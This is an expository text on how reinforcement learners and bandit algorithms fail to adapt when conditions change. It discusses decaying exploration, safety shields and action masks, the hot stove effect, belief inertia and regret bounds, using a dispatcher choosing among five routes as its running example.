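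A system can lose the ability to adapt long before it stops exploring. *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (2017) reports an experiment with a learner that chose which of several input signals to study. The experimenters replaced one signal with an easier one when the learner's decaying exploration rate, ε, fell below a chosen value, and they repeated this for 14 values between 1 and 0.1. The learner consistently found the new best policy if ε was above a "point-of-no-return" at the time of the swap, and otherwise settled on the old one. Because ε keeps falling while the learner gathers evidence about the change, a rate that looks high enough when the change happens may run out too early. The paper presents the result as a sign that the algorithm is stable, which is true, but below the point of no return the algorithm converges to an outdated policy.

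A constant exploration rate can also outperform a decaying one for reasons unrelated to late changes. *Decentralized AP selection using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) compared schedules in a small simulated Wi-Fi network where all the devices were learning which access point to join. A low constant ε satisfied more devices than an ε that decayed as 1/t or 1/√t. The paper's explanation is that each device's choice affects the others, so the devices learn little of use when they all explore heavily at the start.

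### Entropy bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose actions. The network often gives a probability for each action, and designers encourage exploration by rewarding it for keeping those probabilities spread out. The measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i. The system maximises expected reward plus λH, where λ is the weight on the entropy bonus.

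If there is only one situation, as for the dispatcher, the best probabilities are proportional to e^(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is the estimated reward of option i. With λ = 0.1, this value is e⁵ for A and 1 for each of the other four routes, so the dispatcher takes B about once in 152 steps. With λ = 0.05, it takes B about once in 22,000 steps. Halving the weight on the bonus makes the average wait about 145 times as long, whereas halving ε only doubles it. The bonus also leads to the fewest trials of the options that looked worst before the change, while ε-greedy exploration tries all options except the current favourite equally often.

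Some designers keep λ fixed and others reduce it over time. Wang and colleagues note that analyses of stable environments often lead to schedules in which λ falls like 1/√t. If the dispatcher set λ to exactly 1/√t, its chance of picking B at step 10,000 would be about e^(−50), which is effectively zero. Setting ε to 1/√t instead would give about 17 tries of B in the next 10,000 steps. For probabilities of this exponential form, Singh and colleagues' guarantee uses a much slower schedule, in which λ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of visits.

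Of the two most common algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) can keep exploration from fading to zero by automatically adjusting λ to push the policy's entropy towards a target. The other, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns how much random noise to add to its actions, and *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that PPO has no mechanism to keep that noise above any level. SAC's target works much like a floor on ε, but it controls the overall spread of choices and doesn't guarantee a minimum number of trials for any particular option. Designers also usually choose the target for a stable environment, which is why Wang and colleagues propose adjusting λ in response to signs of change instead.

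### Random and directed exploration

ε-greedy choices and entropy bonuses are undirected forms of exploration, because they add randomness without regard to how much the system knows about each option. Directed exploration favours the options about which the system is most uncertain. UCB-1 does this with its bonus for rarely tried options, and in deep reinforcement learning, curiosity methods give extra reward for reaching situations that the system has rarely seen or predicts poorly.

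Directed exploration wastes fewer trials. Auer and colleagues compared several rules on seven bandit problems, each with 100,000 plays. A well-tuned version of decaying ε-greedy almost always performed best, but it did worse on some problems with many poor options because it spread its exploratory trials evenly over all the options. No value of the constant c worked reasonably well on every problem, and performance fell quickly when c was wrong. A variant of UCB needed no such tuning and usually did about as well as the well-tuned ε-greedy rule.

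But most measures of uncertainty assume that old observations are still valid. If the dispatcher has visited B 200 times, B counts as well known, so its bonus for unfamiliarity will be small and, in UCB-1, will grow slowly. Curiosity methods have a related problem. Wang and colleagues observe that a change can make a different policy the best one without producing situations that look new. This happens, for example, when only the payment on B changes.

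Another common trick is to start with estimates that are far too high. Suppose a dispatcher with ε = 0 starts with an estimate of 5 for every route and moves it one tenth of the way towards each new payment. It tries each of the four poor routes 22 times before their estimates fall below A's for good. This takes about 130 steps, after which the dispatcher never explores again. The effect is the same as exploring first and then committing, even though nobody wrote down a schedule.

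### The MORPHIN experiments

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) compares a learner on a fixed exploration schedule with one that restarts its schedule after an alarm. Both used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each situation. In the first experiment, the learner started in the centre of a 9×9 grid and had to reach a corner with a reward of 100 while avoiding cells with a penalty of 1. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 1,500 episodes each, moving the goal to the opposite corner every 300 episodes.

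The baseline learner's exploration rate decayed exponentially and never went back up. After each result, it corrected its estimate by a fixed 10% of the error. The other learner, MORPHIN, monitored the total reward of each episode with the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the running average and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. After an alarm, MORPHIN reset its exploration rate to the maximum and restarted the decay, but kept its table of estimates. It also corrected its estimates by a larger fraction of the error when the error was large.

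After the first change, the baseline took 256 episodes on average to converge, and MORPHIN took 136. After the second and third changes, the baseline failed to converge within the 300 episodes available, while MORPHIN took 175 and 168. Over the whole run, the baseline used about 40,700 steps (27 per episode) and MORPHIN used about 23,300 (16 per episode).

This pattern is consistent with a decaying exploration schedule. The baseline adapted slowly to a change at episode 300 but failed to adapt to the same kind of change at episode 600, when its exploration rate was lower. This failure is also more severe than the dispatcher's, because it happened even though the old goal stopped giving rewards and the baseline's rewards visibly dropped. In a bandit problem, such a drop leads the learner to try other options. On the grid, the new goal was several moves away in the opposite direction, so a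 single random move could not reveal it.

In a second experiment of 400 episodes, the researchers added a "jump" action at episode 300, which made a shorter path possible. MORPHIN found it, while the baseline kept to its old path. This case is closer to the improvement on route B, since the old path was as good as before and only the alternative was new. The estimates for the new action started at zero, below the positive estimates that a learner builds up along a working path, so the baseline was unlikely to choose it except at random. MORPHIN had an advantage that the dispatcher lacks, because it could detect the new action, and this triggered the restart.

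De la Rosa and colleagues also simulated traffic signals at an intersection with two lanes. The learner received the number of queued vehicles in each lane and was penalised for congestion and for giving a green light to an empty lane. At episode 3,000, traffic became heavier. MORPHIN detected the change and recovered quickly, while the baseline performed poorly for a long time. After detecting the change, MORPHIN also gained signal phases for heavier traffic, so some of its recovery may have come from having better options.

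When traffic eased at episode 8,000, MORPHIN did not detect the change. The new rewards were within the range of earlier rewards, and the test's sum never passed the threshold. Both learners still did better because the lighter traffic was easier to handle. But MORPHIN did not restart its exploration, so it did not search for a signal plan that might have suited light traffic better.

The experiments show that a fixed schedule can cause lasting failure in a simple task, but they give weaker evidence of how much the restart alone helps, because MORPHIN also changed its learning rate and the researchers did not evaluate the two features separately. They also did not include a learner with a constant exploration rate, which might have done much better than the baseline. Both learners stored their estimates in a table, which is impractical for large problems, and the researchers set the test's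 thresholds by hand to suit the rewards in each task.

### Restarting a schedule

Designers can restart a fixed schedule when conditions change, provided someone or something knows when the change happens. In many experiments, the researchers supply this knowledge. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system whose operators reset ε to 0.5 by hand at the start of each new task. In *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022), the learner restarted its decay at each of three driving tasks, which began at known steps. The study adds that a realistic learner would have to discover such boundaries itself. In one set of experiments in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner also knows when the task has changed. Good results under these conditions show that a system can relearn after a signal, but not that it would have noticed the change without one.

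*ATLAS* suggests automatically raising ε when rewards differ from what the system predicted. This would work if route A closed, but not if route B improved, because the dispatcher's predictions for A would still be accurate.

Restarting the schedule on a timer avoids this problem. Suppose the dispatcher uses ε = 1/t but restarts the count every 1,000 steps. In each cycle it makes about 7.5 random choices, 1.5 of them on B, and loses about 3 in reward. It will usually try B within a cycle or two of the change, however old the system is. Averaged over time, though, it explores as much as it would with a constant ε of 0.0075, and loses as much reward. The designers no longer need to know when the world will change, but they still need some idea of how often it does to choose a sensible cycle length.

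## Options that are ruled out

An exploration schedule can make trials of an option very rare, but excluding the option stops them altogether. Suppose roadworks close route B, and the dispatcher's operator removes it from the list of available routes at step 5,000. The roadworks end at step 10,000 and B's reward becomes 1, but nobody updates the list. The dispatcher never takes B again at any exploration rate, even ε = 1, because its random picks come from the same list.

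### Four kinds of exclusion

Designers use action masks and shields to rule out options. An action mask sets the probability of certain options to zero before the system picks, for example to stop a game-playing program from making illegal moves. A shield blocks options case by case, often after calculating what an option could lead to over the next few steps. The learner may be fully able to learn about an excluded option, but only someone with access to the mask or shield can restore it.

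A learner can also rule out options itself after bad results. A dispatcher with ε = 0 drops route B after one unpaid trip. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, deliberately make such exclusions permanent. Their learner records each action that led to a catastrophe and the situation in which it happened, and never takes that action in that situation again. A fleet of vehicles can share this list, so that every car avoids an action that led to a catastrophe for one of them in the same situation.

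Training data can rule out an option without anyone intending it. In offline learning, a system learns from a fixed log of past decisions without trying anything itself, so it can't learn about route B from a log that contains only trips on route A. Many offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded choices because any estimate for an unrecorded choice is a guess.

Finally, an option may be missing because it did not exist or nobody thought of it when the designers drew up the list. If the city opens a sixth road, the dispatcher cannot choose it. The "jump" action in the MORPHIN experiments was missing in this way until the researchers added it at episode 300. Omissions are the hardest exclusions to review because, unlike banned routes, they do not appear on a list that an operator can read.

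### The self-sealing argument

A wrong exclusion can prevent its own correction. The argument has three premises:

1. An exclusion rests on evidence from one time.
2. Evidence about an option comes from using it.
3. An exclusion stops the use of the option.

If all three hold, the learner cannot use its own experience to correct an exclusion that was wrong from the start or has become wrong since. The dispatcher has the same records on B at step one million as it had at step 5,000.

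The first premise has exceptions. For example, a mask that stops a chess program from moving a rook diagonally stays correct as long as the rules of chess stay the same. The second premise is the most doubtful, because evidence can also come from models, other systems and people. The third fails if the system still tries the option occasionally, as some systems are designed to do.

A model helps if it connects the unused option to something the system observes. For example, a car can estimate how slippery the road is from gentle braking, and slipperiness also affects what a sharp turn would do. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on this principle. But some models, such as those in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot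 and colleagues, 2026), keep a separate estimate for each action in each situation, so they gain no information about actions the system doesn't take. No model would help the dispatcher, because the rewards on A are unrelated to those on B.

*Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (Park and Puranam, 2020) describes a learner that values option A at 50 and option B at 100, although A is really worth 150. The learner chooses B, receives 100 as expected, and never discovers that A is better. Other systems can supply the missing evidence if they still use the option that the learner has ruled out.

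Park and Puranam simulated pairs of learners choosing among 50 options, with almost no exploration. Learners who could see their partner's choices and rewards always did better than isolated learners, even though neither partner knew more than the other at the start. The partners began with different wrong estimates, so they tried different options, and each produced evidence about options the other had dropped. When Park and Puranam gave every learner the results of all options in every period, the advantage of having a partner disappeared within a few periods, so a larger sample doesn't explain the benefit.

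Pairs that averaged their estimates, instead of observing each other's results, did better than isolated learners at first and worse later. They soon settled on the same options and stopped gathering evidence about the others. Averaging was the better method when there were many options or little time, because quick agreement avoided a fruitless search.

The shared list of Shperberg and colleagues has the same drawback in a stronger form. Once every car obeys a ban, no car takes the banned action, so there is no new evidence that the ban is out of date.

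A system may also learn from a rival's rewards alone. If a rival earns 1 per trip while the dispatcher's best route earns 1/2, a better option probably exists, even if it isn't on the dispatcher's list. In Park and Puranam's simulations, learners who explored more after seeing a partner earn far higher rewards did better than isolated learners, but only when rewards had little noise.

People can report on an option without the system having to try it. For example, a driver may notice that the roadworks have ended. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that experts could trace a catastrophe to the action that caused it, as investigators already do after aviation accidents. Such an inquiry could also show that a ban is too broad. But a report helps only if it reaches whoever maintains the list of ruled-out options, and an operator who sees steady rewards from route A has little reason to ask for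 one.

### The hot stove effect

The self-sealing argument also applies when a learner rules out options itself. The result is a bias in one direction, which Denrell and March described in 2001 and called the hot stove effect. A learner keeps choosing an option it overestimates, so new results correct the error, but it avoids an option it underestimates, so that error remains. Shperberg and colleagues use the same image, a toddler who touches a hot stove once and never does it again, as an example of good learning. The toddler is right about hot stoves, but will also not find out when the stove has cooled.

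Suppose route A always gives a reward of 0.4, while route B gives 1 on half of its trips and 0 on the rest. B is better, with an average reward of 0.5. The dispatcher takes B twice, then keeps taking it as long as its observed average is at least 0.4.

There is a one in four chance that both trips pay 0. B's average is then 0, which is 0.5 too low, and the dispatcher stops using B for good. There is an equal chance that both trips pay 1, which makes the average 0.5 too high. The dispatcher then keeps using B, and if five of the next ten trips pay 1, as is typical, the average falls to 7/12, or about 0.58. Further trips reduce the overestimate, but the dispatcher never makes the trips that could correct the underestimate.

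A later run of zeros can also push B's average below 0.4. If the dispatcher checks the average after every trip, a random-walk calculation gives it about a 67% chance of eventually abandoning B for the worse route, even though it calculates its averages correctly.

Conditions stay the same in this example, so these dispatchers have learned badly but are not rigid. But changes produce the same two kinds of error. If B improves, the dispatcher's estimate of B becomes too low, and if A gets worse, its estimate of A becomes too high.

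*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) cites experiments and field data that support the effect in people. Researchers have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and why executives take the risks they do. It also affects online reviews. If customers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews, so the poor reviews stay prominent.

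### Denrell's result for options sampled less often

In the older theory, the learner avoids the option completely. Denrell shows that the bias remains even if the learner only samples the option less often. This result covers the ε-greedy rule, under which the dispatcher still occasionally tries neglected routes.

In his main example, rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17, after a first average of +1, but −2/3 after a first average of −1, because one extra sample can do little to correct it. Over all possible first samples, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

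In general, let k be the size of the first sample, h the number of extra samples after a good start and l the number after a bad one. If the learner counts a start as good when it is above the true mean, the expected error is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)).

The error disappears when h = l, that is, when the first results don't affect how much the learner samples. It is proportional to σ, so it is larger for noisier options. A learner that instead takes more samples after poor first results will overestimate the option on average.

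Denrell also proves that the direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on having just two sample sizes, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. The bias is k times the covariance between the first average and 1/(k + n), where k and n are the sizes of the first and second samples. This covariance is negative because a lower first average leads to a smaller n, and so to a larger 1/(k + n).

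A similar result holds for learners that give recent results more weight, which designers often use in changing environments. This weighting makes each new trial count for more, but the bias comes from the difference in the number of trials. In a stable environment, the bias disappears as samples accumulate.

The effect also occurs in Bayesian learners, even though they take account of how little evidence a small sample contains. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over how good the option might be, and updates it by the rules of probability. Denrell finds that when many such learners study options drawn from the prior, their estimates are correct on average, with a mean equal to the prior's mean, but most of the estimates end up below it.

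In the example, half of the options have a true mean below 0, and every learner's prior reflects this. The learners again take two samples, followed by ten more or one more. If the reward variance equals the prior variance, 53.4% of learners end with a negative estimate. If it is five times the prior variance, 57.7% do. Learners with negative estimates have less evidence, so their estimates stay close to 0. Fewer learners have positive estimates, but they have more evidence and their estimates spread further from 0, which balances the average.

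An operator who looked only at the average estimate of a large fleet would see no bias, even though most of the individual systems underrated the option. Better statistics cannot remove this effect, because the Bayesian learners already use their data correctly. The effect disappears if the learner fixes the number of trials in advance.

### Learning traps

A learner that generalises can also exclude options it has never tried. Suppose the dispatcher classifies roads by whether they cross a bridge and whether they carry lorries, and only roads with both are slow. After several slow trips on such roads, it adopts the rule "avoid bridges". All its later trips go well, which appears to confirm the rule. It never discovers that bridges without lorries are fine, so it uses only two of the four types of road when it could use three.

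Psychologists call a stable false belief of this kind a learning trap. More experience does not help, because the rule determines which experiences the learner has. The dispatcher could escape with a single trip over a quiet bridge, but that trip looks bad under the current rule, and a dispatcher that judges its rule by recent rewards has no reason to make it.

### What a shield does

Shperberg and colleagues define a shield as a function S(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is safe in situation s and 0 if it is not. If the learner's policy picks action a with probability π(a|s), the shielded policy picks it with probability

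π(a|s) · S(s, a) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of all the actions that pass the shield. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If no action passes, the system switches to a default policy.

The dispatcher with ε = 0.1 takes A with probability 0.92 and each other route with probability 0.02. If a shield blocks B, B's probability becomes 0 and the other four sum to Z = 0.98. Dividing them by Z raises A's probability to about 0.939 and those of C, D and E to about 0.0204 each.

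Most environments involve chance, so many shields limit the probability of harm. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows an action if the system can still remain safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. In most of their experiments, h was 100 and θ was 5%. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a relative limit instead. The shield allows an action if its risk multiplied by a constant δ is no greater than the lowest risk among the available actions. With δ = 0.5, for example, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves at least one action to choose, but like the absolute limit, it depends on a model that predicts the risks correctly.

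### Wrong and outdated shields

Shperberg and colleagues point out that a shield with errors can discard actions that are both safe and optimal. Some errors come from simplification. Designers who build a shield in advance have to analyse every combination of situation and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Könighofer and colleagues, designers of large systems have relied on approximations, which can make a shield so restrictive that the learner cannot find its best policy.

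Storage can introduce errors too. Shperberg and colleagues suggest saving memory with a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a list that sometimes reports an item as present when it is not. The filter would block every recorded catastrophe, but also some safe actions. They also propose deleting entries that the system rarely encounters, which would free memory and, as a side effect, let the system retest some old bans.

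A learner that builds its own shield may also ban the wrong action. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of situations in which every action leads to the next situation and the last one is a disaster. The real mistake is the action that led into the chain. A learner that bans the final action before the disaster rules out a harmless action and can still make the real mistake. Their method avoids this by assuming that the learner receives a correct safety label for each action. It also assumes that the labels are the same in every task, so a ban never becomes outdated.

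A shield that was accurate at first can become wrong, because the environment may change after designers have built the model behind it (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*). Unjustified interventions can then reduce performance on both the shield's own objective and the controller's. In the five-route example, if the ban on B stays in place after the roadworks end, the dispatcher loses 1/2 per step.

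The learner also gets no information about why an action is banned. Könighofer and colleagues explain that an unshielded learner finds out which actions are dangerous through negative rewards. A shield blocks those actions, so the learner never receives the negative rewards and may rate a dangerous action as a good alternative.

Könighofer and colleagues tested an "informed shield" on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. This shield blocked some of the learner's actions and gave it a negative reward for each one blocked. Learners with either this shield or one that only blocked actions performed better during training than learners without a shield. But once the shield was off, their policies were less safe than those of unshielded learners in most experiments. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

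This makes an outdated shield harder to remove. The operator can't simply switch it off to see whether the ban on B is still necessary, because the learner may depend on the same shield to avoid other dangers. If the ban is wrong, an informed shield could also teach the learner, through negative rewards, that B is bad, and the learner might keep avoiding B after the operator lifts the ban.

### Shields that update

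Designers can respond by updating the shield as new data arrive. Pranger and colleagues did this with a shield that could override the traffic-signal controller at a junction. It balanced the difference in queue lengths between the two directions against a fixed penalty for each intervention. It predicted the queues by counting how often each situation followed each action, and it multiplied the old counts by a factor λ whenever a new observation arrived. The total weight of all observations approaches that of 10 new ones when λ = 0.9, and 1.4 when λ = 0.3, the value used in the main experiments.

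In a simulation of a single junction, one road's share of arriving cars rose to 65% after 500 seconds. The controller kept giving each direction 20 seconds of green, and long queues formed. From step 1,000, the program computed a new shield every 500 steps. The shields reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude, although those with a higher penalty for intervening took longer to act. A simulation of part of Helsinki with a blocked motorway had similar results.

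Here the controller was rigid, and the shield made the whole system adaptive. The task suited the shield because cars queue at a red light and the shield could observe the queues on every road. The dispatcher can't observe an unused route in this way. Pranger and colleagues compared their shields with an unshielded controller but not with a shield that never updated, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the updates.

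Kwon and colleagues address changes in physical properties such as friction and mass. They trained a set of basic functions on 1,000 simulated episodes of a robot's movements. A weighted sum of these functions predicts the robot's next position, and the system recalculates the weights from recent movements. If the floor becomes slippery, the recalculated weights change the predictions for all actions, including those the robot hasn't tried since the floor changed.

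The shield works in four steps when the robot is close enough to danger to need a check:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The model predicts the outcome of each one.
3. The shield subtracts a safety margin, which grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate.
4. The robot takes one of the actions with the most room to spare, or the least dangerous one if none is safe.

Kwon and colleagues trained the system on two simulated robots with physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7. They tested it with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with extra obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from dangerous actions, and the combination achieved high rewards with few safety violations in all four tasks. Some of the six comparison methods were similarly safe but achieved much lower rewards, even though these methods received the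 true physical parameters. The full system took 5% to 45% more time per episode than its base method.

Kwon and colleagues also prove that the long-run rate of violations is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε̄ accounts for cases in which no safe action is available. With their target of δ = 2%, and ε̄ = 5%, the limit is about 7%. The proof assumes that the margin stays accurate. But the system sets the margin from errors on actions the robot took, so the margin may be too small for very different actions. They warn of false confidence if the original data cover extreme conditions poorly. They tested the system only in simulation.

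The method can stop blocking an action when conditions change, but the shield only checks actions that the policy proposes. If the policy has almost stopped proposing an action, even an accurate shield will not make the robot try it more often.

### Safety and data from beyond the shield

Brorholt and colleagues study cases where most evidence about an action comes from taking it. Their system is given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It estimates a range for each probability and narrows the range as data accumulate. Suppose the estimated chance of an accident is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield, which is based on the worst case, would block the action, while an optimistic shield would allow it.

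A robust shield can therefore block an action because it is dangerous or because the system has too little data about it. If the ban stops all trials, the range never narrows and the ban remains, as in the self-sealing argument. Brorholt and colleagues observed this when they restricted exploration to permitted actions. Once the shield had found an acceptable route, the learner eventually stopped trying new actions. This kept it from finding better routes in two of the five test environments, but in some others the first route was good enough.

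Their solution lets exploration bypass the shield. With ε = 0.05, the learner picks at random from all actions on one step in twenty, including those the shield would block. On the other steps it takes the best permitted action. This deliberately breaks the third premise, because the learner still sometimes tries excluded actions. In most environments, the adaptive system had about as many safety violations during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities.

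A cautious shield did not always make the final policy safer. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, the learner found a mediocre route early and collected a lot of data on it. The route then looked safer than less familiar ones, and the shield forced the learner to stay on it, even though a safer route might have existed. Optimistic shields allowed more exploration, blocking only actions that earlier results had shown to be dangerous.

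In other environments, strict shields prevented harm but reduced rewards. The table shows average results over 100 runs for different values of h, the number of steps the shield looks ahead. In the first environment, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. In the second, it collects rewards near a dangerous gravity well.

| Steps ahead (h) | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes |
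|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. With updates every 250 episodes, the learner near the gravity well had no unsafe episodes, but its average reward was −2.32. With updates every 2,000 episodes, its average reward was 12.92, but 8.2% of episodes were unsafe. In an environment where an ant must walk around a predator, updating every 250 episodes led to lower rewards and more unsafe episodes than updating every 1,500. A likely reason is that an early update sets restrictions based on very little data.

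Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same. Their method corrects bans that were wrong from the start, and their experiments don't show how quickly it would lift a ban that had been right for a long time. Under the same rule, the dispatcher would take B about once in 100 steps despite the ban, and would see the new payment soon after the roadworks ended. Until then, every trip on B would send a van into the roadworks. That may be acceptable if the van only loses time, but if the trip could injure someone, the evidence for lifting the ban has to come from an inspection, a reliable model or somebody who has already seen the road.

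## When new evidence does not change behaviour

A dispatcher that is allowed to use route B and regularly tries it can still favour route A for thousands of steps. The cause may be belief inertia or loss of plasticity. Belief inertia, in which old results outweigh new ones, can affect any system that stores estimates, including a simple table of averages. Loss of plasticity is a problem in neural networks.

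### A hundred old zeros

With ε = 0.1 and plain averages, B's 200 old zeros delayed the dispatcher's switch by about 10,000 steps. Changing the exploration rate hardly helps. With ε = 0.05, B has only about 100 zeros when conditions change, but the dispatcher then tries B half as often, so the delay is still about 10,000 steps.

If the change comes after N steps, the expected delay is

N + K/ε,

where the K/ε comes from the single zero that the dispatcher recorded when it first tried every route. For N = 10,000, the delay is 10,010 steps at ε = 0.5, 10,100 at ε = 0.05 and 15,000 at ε = 0.001. The length of the history matters far more. A dispatcher that has run for a million steps before the change needs about a million more to respond to it.

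The delay also depends on how much B improves. If B's average payment rises from a to b, and A pays m, the delay is about N(m − a)/(b − m). If B's average had risen from 0 to 0.6 instead of to 1, the delay would have been five times the length of the dispatcher's history.

In the noisy version of the problem, B is worse than A before the change by as much as it is better afterwards, so the dispatcher again takes about as long to switch to B as it had run before the change. If the change comes at step one million and ε = 0.05, the dispatcher has the 185 new results it needs 18,500 steps later. But it averages them with 10,000 old ones, so it keeps to A for about a million steps after the change.

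### Learning rates

A plain average gives each new result less influence than the one before. After the n-th payment, the dispatcher moves its estimate by 1/n of the difference between the payment and the old estimate. After 100 payments of zero, the next payment moves the estimate by only about 1% of that payment's value.

The usual alternative is a constant learning rate α, which moves the estimate the same fraction of the way towards each new payment. Starting from 0, the estimate after n payments of 1 is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1 it is 0.47 after six payments and 0.52 after seven, so the dispatcher switches after about 700 steps, however long it has been running.

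The drawback is that the estimate stays noisy. With α = 0.1, it is about as precise as an average of the last 19 results, and more results do not make it more precise. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the estimate for a route that gives a reward of 1 on half of its trips and 0 on the rest.

| How the dispatcher updates its estimate | Payments of 1 needed before it switches to B | Steps at ε = 0.05 | Noise in the estimate |
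|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, change at step 10,000 | 101 | 10,100 | 0.05 |
| Plain average, change at step 1 million | 10,001 | 1,000,100 | 0.005 |
| α = 0.01 | 69 | 6,900 | 0.035 |
| α = 0.1 | 7 | 700 | 0.115 |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 0.29 |

In the noisy problem before the change, with α = 0.1 and regular trials of every route, the estimates for B, C, D and E would each be above A's about 10% of the time by chance, so the dispatcher would keep leaving the best route.

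A constant learning rate also does not shorten the wait between trials of B. Seven trials take 700 steps at ε = 0.05 but 35,000 at ε = 0.001. The baseline learner in the MORPHIN experiments had a constant learning rate of 10%, but it still failed to adapt because its exploration had declined.

### Discounts and windows

Garivier and Moulines studied two variants of UCB that give an option's old results less weight over time, whether or not the learner tries the option again. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ slightly below 1 at each step. Sliding-window UCB uses only the results of the last τ steps.

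Both methods calculate an option's uncertainty bonus from the results that still count, which has the useful side effect of sending the learner back to options it has ignored. While route B goes unused, its past results lose weight, its bonus grows, and the learner tries it again. Under a constant learning rate, B's zeros keep their full weight until the learner next takes B.

Apart from constants and a shared logarithm, Garivier and Moulines's upper bound on the number of wrong choices by discounted UCB is the sum of two terms. The first, T(1 − γ), comes from relearning what the method has discarded over T steps. The second, Υ/(1 − γ), comes from acting on outdated results after each of Υ changes. The designer has to balance them, because a higher discount factor γ reduces the first and increases the second. For a million steps and one change, the two terms are equal at γ = 0.999, which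 gives the learner a memory of about 1,000 steps.

### How bad one change can be

Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a single change can make three standard rules lose a fixed share of all the reward available, however long the run. In Garivier and Moulines's lower bound on exploration, the change happens to an option that the learner rarely tries. Mendelson and Tadmor's proofs add that the learner rarely tries this option because it ranks it too low based on old results.

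Over T rounds, Explore-Then-Commit with m trials of each option has a worst-case regret of at least T − m. With five options, that is at least 80% of T.

For the ε-greedy rule it is at least T/8, whatever the value of ε. The proof uses the five-route rewards, with the change about halfway through the run:

1. After trying each route once, the dispatcher runs for N steps before the change and at least N steps after it.
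2. At the change, B has one zero from its first trial and one from each random visit since. The dispatcher cannot prefer B until it has made as many new visits.
3. The number of random visits in the N steps after the change has the same distribution as the number in the N steps before it, and the two are independent. With probability at least 1/2, the later number is no larger than the earlier one, and B has still not caught up after N steps.
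4. Until B catches up, every step on which the dispatcher takes its preferred route loses 1/2. The expected loss from these steps is at least (1 − ε)N/4.
5. Random steps lose reward both before and after the change, by more than enough to cover the missing εN/4. With five routes, the total is at least 2 + N(0.25 + 0.85ε). Since N is about T/2, this is at least T/8.

The bound grows with ε, so extra exploration can't rescue the dispatcher here.

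UCB is harder to mislead because it gives neglected options a bonus that leads it to try them again. In Mendelson and Tadmor's example, which uses the version with ξ = 2, no option gives any reward at first. Suppose there are five routes and a million steps, and the routes give no reward for the first 50,000 steps. The scores then depend only on the number of trials, so UCB takes the routes in rotation, 10,000 times each. After that, one route starts to give a reward of 1 and the other four give 0.053.

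All five scores are now equal, so there is a 4/5 chance that UCB next picks one of the poor routes. The small reward raises that route's average by more than the extra trial reduces its bonus, so its score rises above the other four. The same happens at every later step, so UCB stays on a route that gives 0.053 for the remaining 950,000 steps and never detects that another gives 1. The expected loss is about 720,000. In general, the worst-case regret is at least 0.3(1 − 1/K)T once T is larger than 32K ln T, or about 1,200 steps for five routes.

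Mendelson and Tadmor's examples are worst cases, each tailored to a particular algorithm, and their UCB example depends on exact ties and noiseless rewards. In Garivier and Moulines's simulation, UCB-1 quickly found an improvement that came early. But the examples need only one change in conditions, and the ε-greedy example contains nothing unusual.

### Why no window is right

Sliding windows limit belief inertia by design. An ε-greedy dispatcher with ε = 0.05 that averaged only the last 1,000 steps would have about ten visits to B on record, and would switch about 500 steps after the change, when half of those visits were new. Even so, Mendelson and Tadmor show that sliding-window UCB has a worst-case regret of at least

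(1/20) · min{ T, (K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) }

for every window length from K to T, even if the environment changes at most once. The problem itself is easier than that. A randomised algorithm called EXP3.S guarantees regret of order √(KT ln(KT)), so its regret grows roughly like T^(1/2) while that of sliding-window UCB grows at least like T^(2/3).

Short windows perform poorly when conditions never change. If one option gives a slightly higher reward than the rest, UCB needs many results from each to tell them apart, but the window keeps discarding old results. Mendelson and Tadmor choose the difference in reward so that UCB can pick the best option only if at least 15% of the steps in its window went to worse ones. Over T steps, with K options and a window of τ steps, the loss is of order T√(K ln τ/τ), which shrinks as the window gets longer.

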